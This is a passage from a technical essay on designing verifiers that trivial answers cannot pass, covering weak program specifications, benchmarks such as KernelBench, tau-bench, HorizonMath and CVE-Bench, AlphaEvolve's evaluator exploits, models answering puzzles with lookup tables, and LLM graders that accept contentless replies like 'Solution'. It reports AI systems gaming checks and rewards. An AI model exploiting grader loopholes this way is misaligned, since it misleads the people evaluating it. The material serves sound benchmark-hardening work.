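- If every voter has mᵢ = 0, the answer is 0.
- For a single voter with m = 0 and p = 5, the answer is 0.

The correct program satisfies all four, but so does one that always returns 0. A complete specification would require the program to return the smallest payment that wins every vote. With a single voter who has m = 1 and p = 5, the candidate has to pay, so the only acceptable answer would be 5.

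Automatic translation seems to produce many weak specifications. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) considered testing a system that repairs proofs about Rust programs on tasks that other researchers had translated from Dafny. Many of these tasks had tautological conditions, which always hold, so the programs were trivial to verify. Yang and colleagues asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each specification was trivial, and removed the tasks that the majority vote marked as trivial. This left 67 tasks. They don't report how many they started with.

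A verifier can detect some trivial specifications without a language model's judgement. Strelbytska and colleagues translated properties of distributed systems into a form that a verifier could check, then looked for properties that the verifier accepted with an empty proof. Of 13,608 translations that a language model wrote and judged provable, 1,235 (9%) were trivial or vacuous. This test is easy to run, but it would not catch the voting specification, because the degenerate program there needs a short proof.

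### Specifications that hide the implementation

*CLEVER* attempts to write complete specifications without revealing the program. It contains 161 programming problems adapted from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. People wrote all the specifications by hand, which took an average of 25 minutes each, plus 15 minutes for review. They made the specifications non-computable, meaning that Lean cannot run them.

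For the Fibonacci numbers, for example, the specification defines a relation between n and a number f instead of a function that returns f. The relation holds for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If it holds for (n, f₁) and (n + 1, f₂), it also holds for (n + 2, f₁ + f₂). A solver cannot paste this relation into a program and run it. But the relation still contains the rule for adding the previous two numbers, so translating it into a program takes little thought.

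Another problem asks for a program that takes a list q and a number w, and returns true exactly when q reads the same backwards and its sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues first show a leaking specification:

result ↔ (q is a palindrome and sum(q) ≤ w)

GPT-4o copied the right-hand side into its program, and the proof only had to unfold definitions. Their non-computable version has four conditions instead:

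1. result → q is a palindrome
2. result → sum(q) ≤ w
3. q is not a palindrome → not result
4. sum(q) > w → not result

Thakur and colleagues replaced a specification that leaked the program, but this version accepts a program that returns false for every input. Conditions 3 and 4 are the contrapositives of 1 and 2, so they add nothing. The four conditions require true to be the right answer whenever the program returns it, but they never require the program to return true. GPT-4o did not exploit this. It wrote a sensible program that compared q with its reverse, but its proof failed, whereas a proof for the constant program would have been easy.

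The missing condition is that the result must be true if q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Adding it makes the specification complete, but also logically equivalent to the version that revealed the program. Any complete specification determines the output for every input, so a setter can only make the program harder to derive from the specification.

Some functions may be impossible to specify without describing how to compute them. One of the HumanEval problems is MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. A specification of MD5 has to describe the exact computation, and Thakur and colleagues left the problem out, partly because they found no suitable Lean library.

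*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), a later audit of *CLEVER*, corrected the benchmark before using it. *WybeCoder* (2026) calls non-computable specifications an incomplete defence and reports that leaks are common in Verina, another benchmark of verified programs. When a specification contains a function that computes the expected output, a solver can copy the function and prove the result by reflexivity, just as `rfl` proves that a restated set equals itself.

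*WybeCoder* therefore lets specifications leak but requires the solver's program to be imperative, which means that it updates variables step by step. For the Fibonacci numbers, this could be a loop that keeps two consecutive values, a and b, and repeatedly replaces them with b and a + b. The specification can use the recursive definition fib(n), but the loop looks different, so the solver has to connect the two by stating an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that a = fib(i) and b = fib(i + 1) after i repetitions.

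This approach is promising for algorithms that need a loop, because the solver still has to do real work after reading the answer in the specification. It would probably help less with the farm task, where the whole program is one formula. It also rejects good programs that use recursion.

### Tests and examples

Tests on particular inputs give a solver another way to avoid the intended work. Suppose a photo editor crashes when rotating a picture, and the setter asks an automatic repair tool for a patch that makes all the tests pass. If the only test of rotation checks that the program doesn't crash, the tool can delete the code that rotates the picture. A test that compares the rotated picture with the expected one would reject this patch. The setter can also require the patched program to behave as before on every input the old program handled correctly, but must then know which inputs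 those are.

When a task consists of examples, the solver can memorise them. Helff and colleagues measured how often models do this in their puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. They used 1,000 tasks in four equal groups of increasing difficulty, and each model gave one answer per task.

To detect lists, Helff and colleagues checked each answer twice, once on the original task and once on a copy in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours, lengths and other attributes. The rule "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list that begins "train 0 is eastbound" fails because train 0 is now called t1. The test needs only the solver's original answer, so they could apply it to models whose internal workings are secret.

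These are the results for the 250 hardest tasks. The final column is the sum of the previous two and shows the score from a grader that checked only the original labels.

| Model | Correct under both sets of names | Correct only under the original names | Score from the original labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
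| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5 nano would have ranked first, although it found a genuine rule for only 3% of these tasks. With more computation per task, GPT-5 mini gave more tabulated answers but also found more genuine rules.

Only models trained on verifiers' verdicts tabulated (OpenAI's presumably were), but two earlier OLMo-3 models with the same kind of training, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, never did. OLMo-3.1 32B had more of that training and gave 13 tabulated answers across all 1,000 tasks.

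To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. They rewarded one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the labels after renaming. From about step 250, the copy trained on the original labels earned increasing reward for answers that would fail under new names. By the end, its average reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10, than the renaming test would have given it. The other copy showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that the weaker check caused the tabulation, though it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle.

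Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A solver could instead describe each eastbound train by all its attributes: "a train is eastbound if it has exactly one short red car and two long blue ones, or exactly three short green cars", and so on. This is still a table, but it passes after renaming because the attributes stay the same. Testing it on trains the solver has not seen would usually expose it.

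However, testing on new trains can also penalise a genuine rule. If the only examples are an eastbound train with a red car and a westbound train with a blue car, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit. The two rules classify a train with only green cars differently, and the solver cannot know which one the setter intended. Renaming the trains and cars never causes this problem, because a rule that mentions no individual train or car gives the same results before and after.

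### When the correct output hardly changes

A constant program can pass a large number of random tests if the correct output is also constant. This happened in KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI systems receive a piece of code and write a faster version for a graphics processor. Such a program is called a kernel. The grader runs it on random inputs and compares the results with those of the original code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found tasks whose output does not respond to these inputs, and gives two examples:

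mean(softmax(x)) and relu(x − 2)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. For instance, it turns (1, 2, 3) into roughly (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The mean of the output is always 1 divided by the length of the list. If a task asks for a kernel that computes this mean, a kernel that returns 1/3 for every list of three numbers is correct and will pass any valid test. It's also the fastest possible kernel. The problem is the task, which asks for a long computation with a known result, so the setter can only remove or replace the task.

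Suppose a task asks for a kernel that computes relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the random test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is always negative, and a kernel that always returns 0 passes. That kernel is wrong, since the output for x = 5 should be 3. The task setter can keep the task and include some test inputs above 2.

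*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) automatically filters tasks from KernelBench's first two levels. It removes a task if the output varies by less than 0.01 between random inputs, or if the standard deviation of the output is below 0.01 across different inputs and model settings. It also removes tasks with very small outputs, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer. For example, if a grader tolerates errors of up to 0.01 and every correct output is below 0.01, a kernel that returns 0 will pass.

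The filter also uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find original code that does redundant work. The score depends on speed, and if the original code computes something that doesn't affect its output, a solver can produce a much faster kernel by deleting that part. Deleting it is a legitimate optimisation, but it shows little about the solver's ability to program a graphics processor.

Measuring how much the output varies cannot distinguish the softmax task from the relu task. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1, the filter would discard both, although better inputs would fix one of them. A benchmark with plenty of tasks can reasonably lose a fixable one in exchange for a check that needs no human judgement.

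### Matching the defence to the program

The integer square root can illustrate how these defences differ. Suppose a solver submits one of three programs: a call to `isqrt`, a program that always returns 0, or a table of correct answers for the inputs that the setter tests. The constant program passes if the setter has carelessly required only z² ≤ n and forgotten that n < (z + 1)². The table passes if the setter only runs tests. Adding one defence at a time gives these results:

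| Added defence | Call to `isqrt` | Always 0, where the condition is only z² ≤ n | Table of the tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves of the condition, with a proof for every n | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `isqrt` hidden from the program | Passes only under another name | Passes | Passes |
| Grammar with arithmetic, comparisons and loops | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New test inputs, same condition | Passes | Passes | Fails |
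| Limit on the program's length | Passes | Passes | Fails if the table is too long |

Hiding one function leaves its synonyms available, such as a library function that computes ordinary square roots, whose output needs only rounding. A grammar or a permitted vocabulary avoids this problem. Testing on new inputs doesn't rule out the constant program that returns 0, because 0² ≤ n holds for every n. It would if the grader compared the output with a known correct value. Renaming isn't possible here, because the numbers 9 and 10 are not arbitrary labels.

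A length limit works only against lookup tables. Restated and vacuous programs are usually shorter than the intended one, so rewarding brevity encourages them.

The complete condition and the grammar together exclude all three programs, but a program they accept may still be too slow for the setter. A loop can try z = 0, 1, 2, ... until (z + 1)² exceeds n, using only addition, multiplication and comparison. For n = 10⁴⁰ it needs 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. A program that starts with the range from 0 to n and repeatedly halves it needs about 133 steps. Both programs satisfy the condition on z and the grammar, so a setter who needs the fast one has to impose a time limit and include some large values of n in the tests.

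## Setting scientific targets that a trivial object cannot meet

A setter who wants a program for integer square roots can specify exactly what it must do. It is much harder to specify a useful drug, a new material or an interesting geometric arrangement, so the verifier usually computes a score or runs a simulation and accepts whatever scores well enough. Unwanted answers can pass for two separate reasons.

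Sometimes the written condition is only a proxy for usefulness or novelty. A chemist who wants a useful new molecule might ask for one that obeys the rules of chemical bonding and does not appear in a database. Adding a carbon atom, with its hydrogens, to a molecule from the database will often produce one that meets both requirements, and the verifier correctly accepts it whether or not it is useful.

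Numerical tolerance is a different problem. Computers usually round numbers, so a verifier has to accept anything close enough to the target. If the task is to find the exact value of e^(π√163) and the verifier compares 20 significant digits, it will accept the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. The true value is not a whole number, but it differs from this one by less than a trillionth. A verifier with more precise arithmetic would reject this answer but still accept the molecule, because the molecule does meet the condition.

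### Two exploits by AlphaEvolve

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran into both problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an evaluator scores the object each version produces, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

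A search like this also finds mistakes in the evaluator, because exploiting them can raise the score. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve used loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

In a large group of people, let ρ be the share of pairs who know each other, and let t be the share of trios in which all three know each other. One test question was how small t can be for a given ρ. If ρ = 1/2, t can be 0, because the group can be split in half so that everyone knows only the people in the other half. If ρ = 2/3, the smallest possible t is 2/9, which comes from splitting the group into three equal parts in the same way. Alexander Razborov had already found the minimum for every ρ, so the answer was known.

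AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each of which gives a point (ρ, t) on a graph. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible. The intended solution was a set of points along Razborov's curve, but AlphaEvolve achieved an area smaller than the area under that curve, which should have been impossible.

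The mistake was to join the points with straight lines. The curve bulges upwards between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, so the line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) runs below it. At the midpoint, ρ = 7/12, the line is at t = 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. The networks were all genuine, but the lines between them passed through values that no network can reach. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

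The missing clause was that the area must never be smaller than the networks justify. Georgiev and colleagues added it with conservative bounds. Removing a link between two people never creates a new trio, so if a network has a given t, the minimum t at any smaller ρ is no higher. Adding links raises t by at most three times the increase in ρ. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. At ρ = 7/12, the same two networks now give a bound of 0.222, which is much too high, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by finding a better network. With the new score, it converged on the correct curve.

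The evaluator in that exploit correctly measured the wrong area, so rounding played no part. In another problem, the condition was sound but the evaluator could not check it accurately. The task was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Each shift t between 0 and 1 gives an integral of f(x)f(x + t) over all x, and the score is the smallest of these integrals divided by the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians have proved that the score cannot exceed 0.411, and they know functions that reach about 0.37.

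AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. Numerical estimates of integrals can be badly wrong because they depend on the function's values at a limited number of points. For example, a function could equal 1 within a millionth of each multiple of 0.01 and 0 everywhere else. Its integral from 0 to 1 would be 0.0002, but a program that samples only the multiples of 0.01 would report 1.

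The specification here lacks a limit on how irregular f can be. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The integrals then become finite sums, so the verifier can't miss anything f does between sample points. They didn't rerun the problem, but the same restriction worked well on several similar ones.

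### Exact arithmetic and safe margins

Exact checks are slower than approximate ones, and a search may need millions of checks. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, with a slower one that used fractions, which need no rounding. They describe the fast verifier as leaky. It makes sense to search with the fast verifier and check the final result with the slow one, as long as the search doesn't spend all its time on objects that the slow verifier will reject.

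If the object involves irrational numbers, a program may only find an approximation to it. In the kissing problem, the task is to place as many unit spheres as possible around a central one so that all touch it and none overlap. The evaluator adds up the overlaps, and a correct arrangement has a total of 0. Rounding often prevents a program from reaching exactly 0, so Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, then proved that an exact arrangement exists. In 11 dimensions, this raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

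They stopped short of a proof in a problem about spherical designs. A design is a finite set of points on a sphere that gives the same average as the whole sphere for every polynomial up to some degree. They accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸ and describe the results as high-precision candidates. A theorem would also require a computer-assisted proof that an exact design lies near the candidate.

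Another option is to claim a value below the estimate. A three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. The two earlier candidates have volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, so even the lower bound appears to be a new record.

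### Excluding known and nearly known objects

For many problems, the setters could predict which unwanted objects would score well and add a clause in advance. These examples also come from the AlphaEvolve experiments:

| Task | Unwanted object | Why it could score well | Clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a network that violates Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about how often patterns occur | A completely uniform network | The two sides of the inequality are equal, so it is almost a violation | Penalty for being nearly uniform |
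| Find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance | A polygon with several vertices bunched together | Its distances are almost equal | Larger penalty for shorter sides |
| Arrange identical infinite cylinders so that each touches all the others | Nearly parallel cylinders | The calculated distances are inaccurate | All contacts must lie in a cube with side 100 |
| Place points so that no k of them form a convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on a line | Rounding can hide a polygon | Rejection of tiny distances and triangles |

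With unlimited numerical precision, only the uniform network would still be a problem. It makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so it is not a counterexample, but a search for the highest score tends to stop there. A penalty moves the search elsewhere, but it also lowers the score of any genuine counterexample that is almost uniform. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, and the penalty makes this slightly weaker evidence that none exists.

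In the cylinder problem, the results show that the tolerance did not let a false solution pass. An error of 0 would mean that every pair of cylinders touches. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reached an error of around 10⁻²³, and other mathematicians had already proved that an exact arrangement exists. For eight, it never got below 0.003. Almost any threshold between these two errors would accept the first result and reject the second.

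A setter can also require the object to beat the best published result. This excludes every known object without anyone having to predict the trivial ones. It works best when the score is a whole number, as with 593 spheres. When the score can vary continuously, a negligible improvement is enough. In a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In a problem about packing circles into a square, other researchers improved on AlphaEvolve's record in later decimal places, and a brief new run then beat theirs. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains there depend largely on how much computation someone is willing to use. The setter should therefore also require a minimum improvement, but choosing it takes some knowledge of the problem.

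The choice of test cases can also leave out part of the task. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of an n-by-n grid. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. Its program was optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other values of n. This gap is easy to fix by testing other values as well.

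### Formulas for unsolved constants

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. Ten have known answers and the rest were unsolved when the researchers collected them. Most require a closed form for a constant that mathematicians can calculate numerically but cannot write as a formula.

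One such constant, I₀, is a complicated integral from a calculation in mathematical physics. Its value begins 1.77425. The verifier calculates the integral to many digits and checks that the submitted answer matches to 20 digits, or to as many as the reference value has if that is fewer.

The integral itself would pass this test, since it agrees with the reference to every digit. A more precise comparison would not help. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the form of the answer. It must be a finite expression built from:

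- rational and algebraic numbers;
- standard constants such as π and e;
- exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric and hyperbolic functions;
- special functions included in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic.

The rules forbid unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits and implicit definitions, as well as programs that integrate numerically or search for roots. For I₀, the instructions also forbid a transformed version of the original integral and a decimal value typed in by hand. A language model, which Wang and colleagues call the compliance checker, reads each submission and rejects any that break the rules.

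GPT-5.4 Pro found an answer that passed:

I₀ = Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

It agrees with the integral to 140 digits. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. It is also usually defined by an integral, but like the Lambert W function, it is well studied and standard software can evaluate it.

The rule about special functions seems to permit some trivial answers, because mpmath includes very general functions. For example, a solver asked for a closed form of the series 1 + 1/(1!)² + 1/(2!)² + … could write `hyper([], [1], 1)`, using mpmath's generalised hypergeometric function. This answer uses only a permitted function, but it is the same series in shorter notation. A setter could prevent this by listing the permitted functions for each problem.

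Numerical tolerance is a separate weakness, because a formula can match a constant by chance. In formulas of the form a + bπ + ce with whole-number coefficients, there are about 10²⁰ ways to choose positive b and c with up to ten digits each, and for each choice some a brings the total within 1 of the target. So one of these formulas will probably agree with any given constant to about 20 decimal places. HorizonMath's prompts show at most five significant digits of the constant to discourage this kind of fitting. This is a weak defence against a solver that can run code, because the solver can calculate more digits from the definition.

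A better test would compare the number of matching digits with the length of the formula. The formula for I₀ contains only a few small numbers, so a 140-digit match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a 20-digit match is no evidence for a formula with two ten-digit coefficients. Wang and colleagues treat accepted formulas as strong conjectures until someone proves them.

They also counted the answers that passed the numerical test but broke the rules. The last column below adds these to the number of problems each model solved.

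| Model | Passed numerically but broke the rules | Solved under the rules | Total without the compliance checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort, in Codex | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 8 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 13 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

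Without the checker, GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, would appear to solve 53% of the benchmark instead of 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol Max, which solved the most problems under the rules, would fall to third place. Wang and colleagues link the high counts for the GPT models to the fact that these models attempted more problems.

These figures show that the benchmark needs a compliance checker, but not that this one is accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate answers. The best evidence for it is that experts verified the solutions to all six unsolved problems on which they report new results. Only four of these are formulas, so the sample is small, and it gives no evidence of how often the checker rejects good answers. An expert could estimate this by reading some of the 147 rejected answers.

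### Molecules and materials

The molecule with an extra carbon atom is valid and absent from the database. The chemist could exclude it by requiring a minimum distance from every known molecule, which a program can measure by comparing the molecules' fragments. However, one extra carbon atom sometimes changes a drug's effect considerably, so a strict limit would also reject some useful discoveries.

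The setter can avoid choosing a distance by comparing the AI system with a trivial baseline. The setter can write a short program that adds carbon atoms at random and score its output the same way as the AI system's. If the two get similar scores, the score does not measure skill at designing molecules.

Some current work checks for exact copies. *PairIT* (2026) describes a system that starts from a seed molecule and proposes better ones. Its examples mark any output that duplicates the seed, and a separate analysis sorts unsuccessful molecules by why they failed. The examples also highlight molecules that a predictive model gives a probability above 0.5 of belonging to the desired class. A laboratory would still have to test whether those molecules have the property.

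Novelty is harder to establish for materials. In 2023, *Nature* published an article about a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) cites it as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. *Nature* published an author correction in 2026, and *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) gives the title with "inorganic" in place of "novel".

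A search by name or chemical formula is not enough to show that a material is new. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regular positions, while a known crystal with the same formula has them mixed at random over those positions. Powder X-ray measurements of the two can look similar, so a program that searches only for the predicted arrangement could report a new material when the sample is the known one. The target should also require the measurements to fit the new structure better than any known alternative, including disordered ones. Software can compare the candidates, but a crystallographer may have to decide which alternatives are plausible and whether the data can distinguish them.

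AI models can also generate crystal structures that are already known. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* cites a 2026 article in *Materials Horizons* whose title states that MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, "predicts compounds from the training dataset". A program can search the training data for exact copies, but disordered versions again make the comparison harder.

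### What a program can check and what needs an expert

A program can carry out many of these additions. It can use exact fractions, reject objects too close to a known one, compare a result with the published record, and score a trivial baseline. But a person still has to choose the distance, the record and the baseline. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

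Some mistakes become visible only when an expert studies the result. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a set of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, that has few different sums and products. In the known construction, the larger of the two counts is about N^(3/2). With p around a billion and N around 30,000, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The score was accurate, but the researchers wanted to know what happens as N grows without limit. After analysing the construction, they concluded that its advantage came from the small size of N and would disappear for large N.

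More computation would not have settled this. The advantage shrinks as log log N grows, and log log N rises only from about 2.3 to 5.4 as N goes from 30,000 to 10¹⁰⁰. No computer could test a set large enough to show the trend, so the researchers had to work out how the construction behaves for large N.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of unsolved problems, each with its own verifier that mathematicians help to write (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*). Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). When a verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page. However, the solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician has confirmed it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

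## Testing the verifier before relying on it

No mathematician can confirm every accepted answer in a large benchmark, so the setter has to test the verifier in advance and then read a sample of the answers it accepts.

### Submitting answers that do no work

The cheapest test needs no AI model. For every task, the setter submits:

- nothing, such as an empty reply or an agent that takes no action;
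- a constant, such as 0, the empty set or whichever output is most often correct;
- the question itself, such as the set-builder description of the solutions;
- an object the setter knows to be trivial, such as the starting code without any changes.

Submitting a constant as a test answer would have shown that the program specification accepts 0 for every input, and submitting the question restated as an answer would have shown that the Lean graders accept `sInf S`.

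Submitting nothing can be surprisingly successful. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records, subject to the company's rules. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left.

Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and that an agent returning empty responses passes all of them. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than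 the agent returning empty responses.

Handling these requests correctly requires leaving the database unchanged, but that isn't enough. The setter could also require the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal to the customer. A simpler improvement is to report scores on the impossible tasks separately, so that readers can see that the idle agent gets 100% on those and 0% on the rest.

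In another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks. Any grader that only checks whether the reply contains the correct answer has this weakness, because a solver can list every possible answer.

A trivial submission can also produce the evidence a verifier checks for without completing the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, this flaw overstated performance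 by 32.5%.

Accepting a trivial submission isn't always a mistake, since an empty list is sometimes the correct answer. The setter therefore has to check each task that a trivial submission passes, and should include enough tasks that trivial submissions fail.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, designed their verifiers with trivial submissions in mind. Their benchmark has 69 software projects, each of which an agent develops over 5 to 15 steps. These are some of the submissions that their checks reject:

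| Submission | Why it could pass | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A web-page layout program that always outputs `display: block` | This value is correct for most elements | An element counts only if all its layout values are correct |
| An interpreter for the Lua programming language whose `assert` command never fails | Every test program runs to the end | Some test programs must stop with an error |
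| The previous step's code, unchanged | It still does everything it did before | Each step includes tests that the previous code fails |
| Code that stops some tests from running | A test that doesn't run can't report a failure | The step earns nothing if too few tests run |
| A cryptographic function that stores its outputs and returns them when an input repeats | The speed test repeats its inputs | The inputs change slightly on every timed call |

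The stored outputs are a tabulated answer, but an early version of the verifier did not detect this. It measured a 194-fold speedup for them, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution.

Zeng and colleagues found some of these weaknesses by attacking their own verifiers. After each successful attack, they added a check and ran it on both the attack and their reference solutions. The reference solutions are essential because a verifier that rejects everything would also reject every trivial submission. The setter should therefore also test the verifier on known good answers, preferably several that look different.

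This test is worth repeating from time to time. In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke because the websites they used had changed. As a result, the benchmark understated a leading open agent's performance in that section by 28 percentage points.

### Graders of free-text answers

When solvers write answers in ordinary notation, a grader has to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer. It can do this by parsing both expressions with a computer algebra system and testing whether they are equal.

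Like Lean's tactics, such a program can evaluate an answer that only restates the question, and so do the computation the solver was supposed to do. Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7, which is 2, and a solver replies "2^10 mod 7". If the grader uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, it might translate the reply as `Mod(2**10, 7)`. SymPy immediately evaluates this expression to 2, so the grader compares 2 with 2 and accepts the reply.

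To avoid accepting a reply that just repeats the question's expression, the grader can check the reply's text before parsing it. If the answer is a whole number, the grader can accept only digits. The setter can test the grader by submitting each question's own expression as the answer and checking why it was rejected. A grader that rejects "2^10 mod 7" only because it can't parse "mod" may start accepting it after a software update.

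Symbolic graders also misjudge many ordinary answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a symbolic grader called math-verify gave the correct verdict on 67% of the answers in a public benchmark for graders, while GPT-4o did so for 94%. The benchmark includes answers in words, which symbolic graders aren't designed for. Many people use language models as graders because of this difference in accuracy, but those models can accept replies that contain no answer.

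Zhao and colleagues tested a range of graders on ten such replies, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." Each grader was given a question, its correct answer and one of the replies, and had to mark the reply correct or incorrect. The questions came from five datasets, three in mathematics and two in general subjects. The table shows how often some of the graders marked these replies correct. The last column gives the highest rate for any one reply on any one dataset.

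| Grader | Average over all replies and datasets | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier, trained to grade | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Master-RM-32B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

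GPT-4o's highest rate was on primary-school arithmetic, where it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as correct for more than half of the questions. A low average can hide a serious weakness; General-Verifier, for example, almost never accepted "Solution" but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. The setter should therefore try several contentless replies and check the result for each one.

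These models are all old, so their rates may not apply to current ones. But the test takes so little effort that it is well worth running on whatever grader the setter plans to use.

Removing the question from the grader's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 87.6% to 0% on primary-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school math problems. One possible explanation is that a grader given the question solves it, matches its own solution to the reference, and accepts the reply without checking it closely enough. On one of the general datasets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often need the question to judge such answers.

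Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The retrained graders did best. To train them, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 new examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They made the new examples by generating solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling it wrong. A typical example is a sentence beginning "to solve the problem, we need to find". None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data.

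A grader could achieve a low rate by rejecting nearly everything, so Zhao and colleagues also compared its verdicts on 500 real answers with those of human graders. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The smaller retrained model scored 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, and the larger one scored 0.87. The retraining therefore seems to have fixed this weakness with little loss of accuracy on real answers. However, the test replies resemble the training examples, since most are also ways of starting a solution. Zhao and colleagues suggest also testing phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

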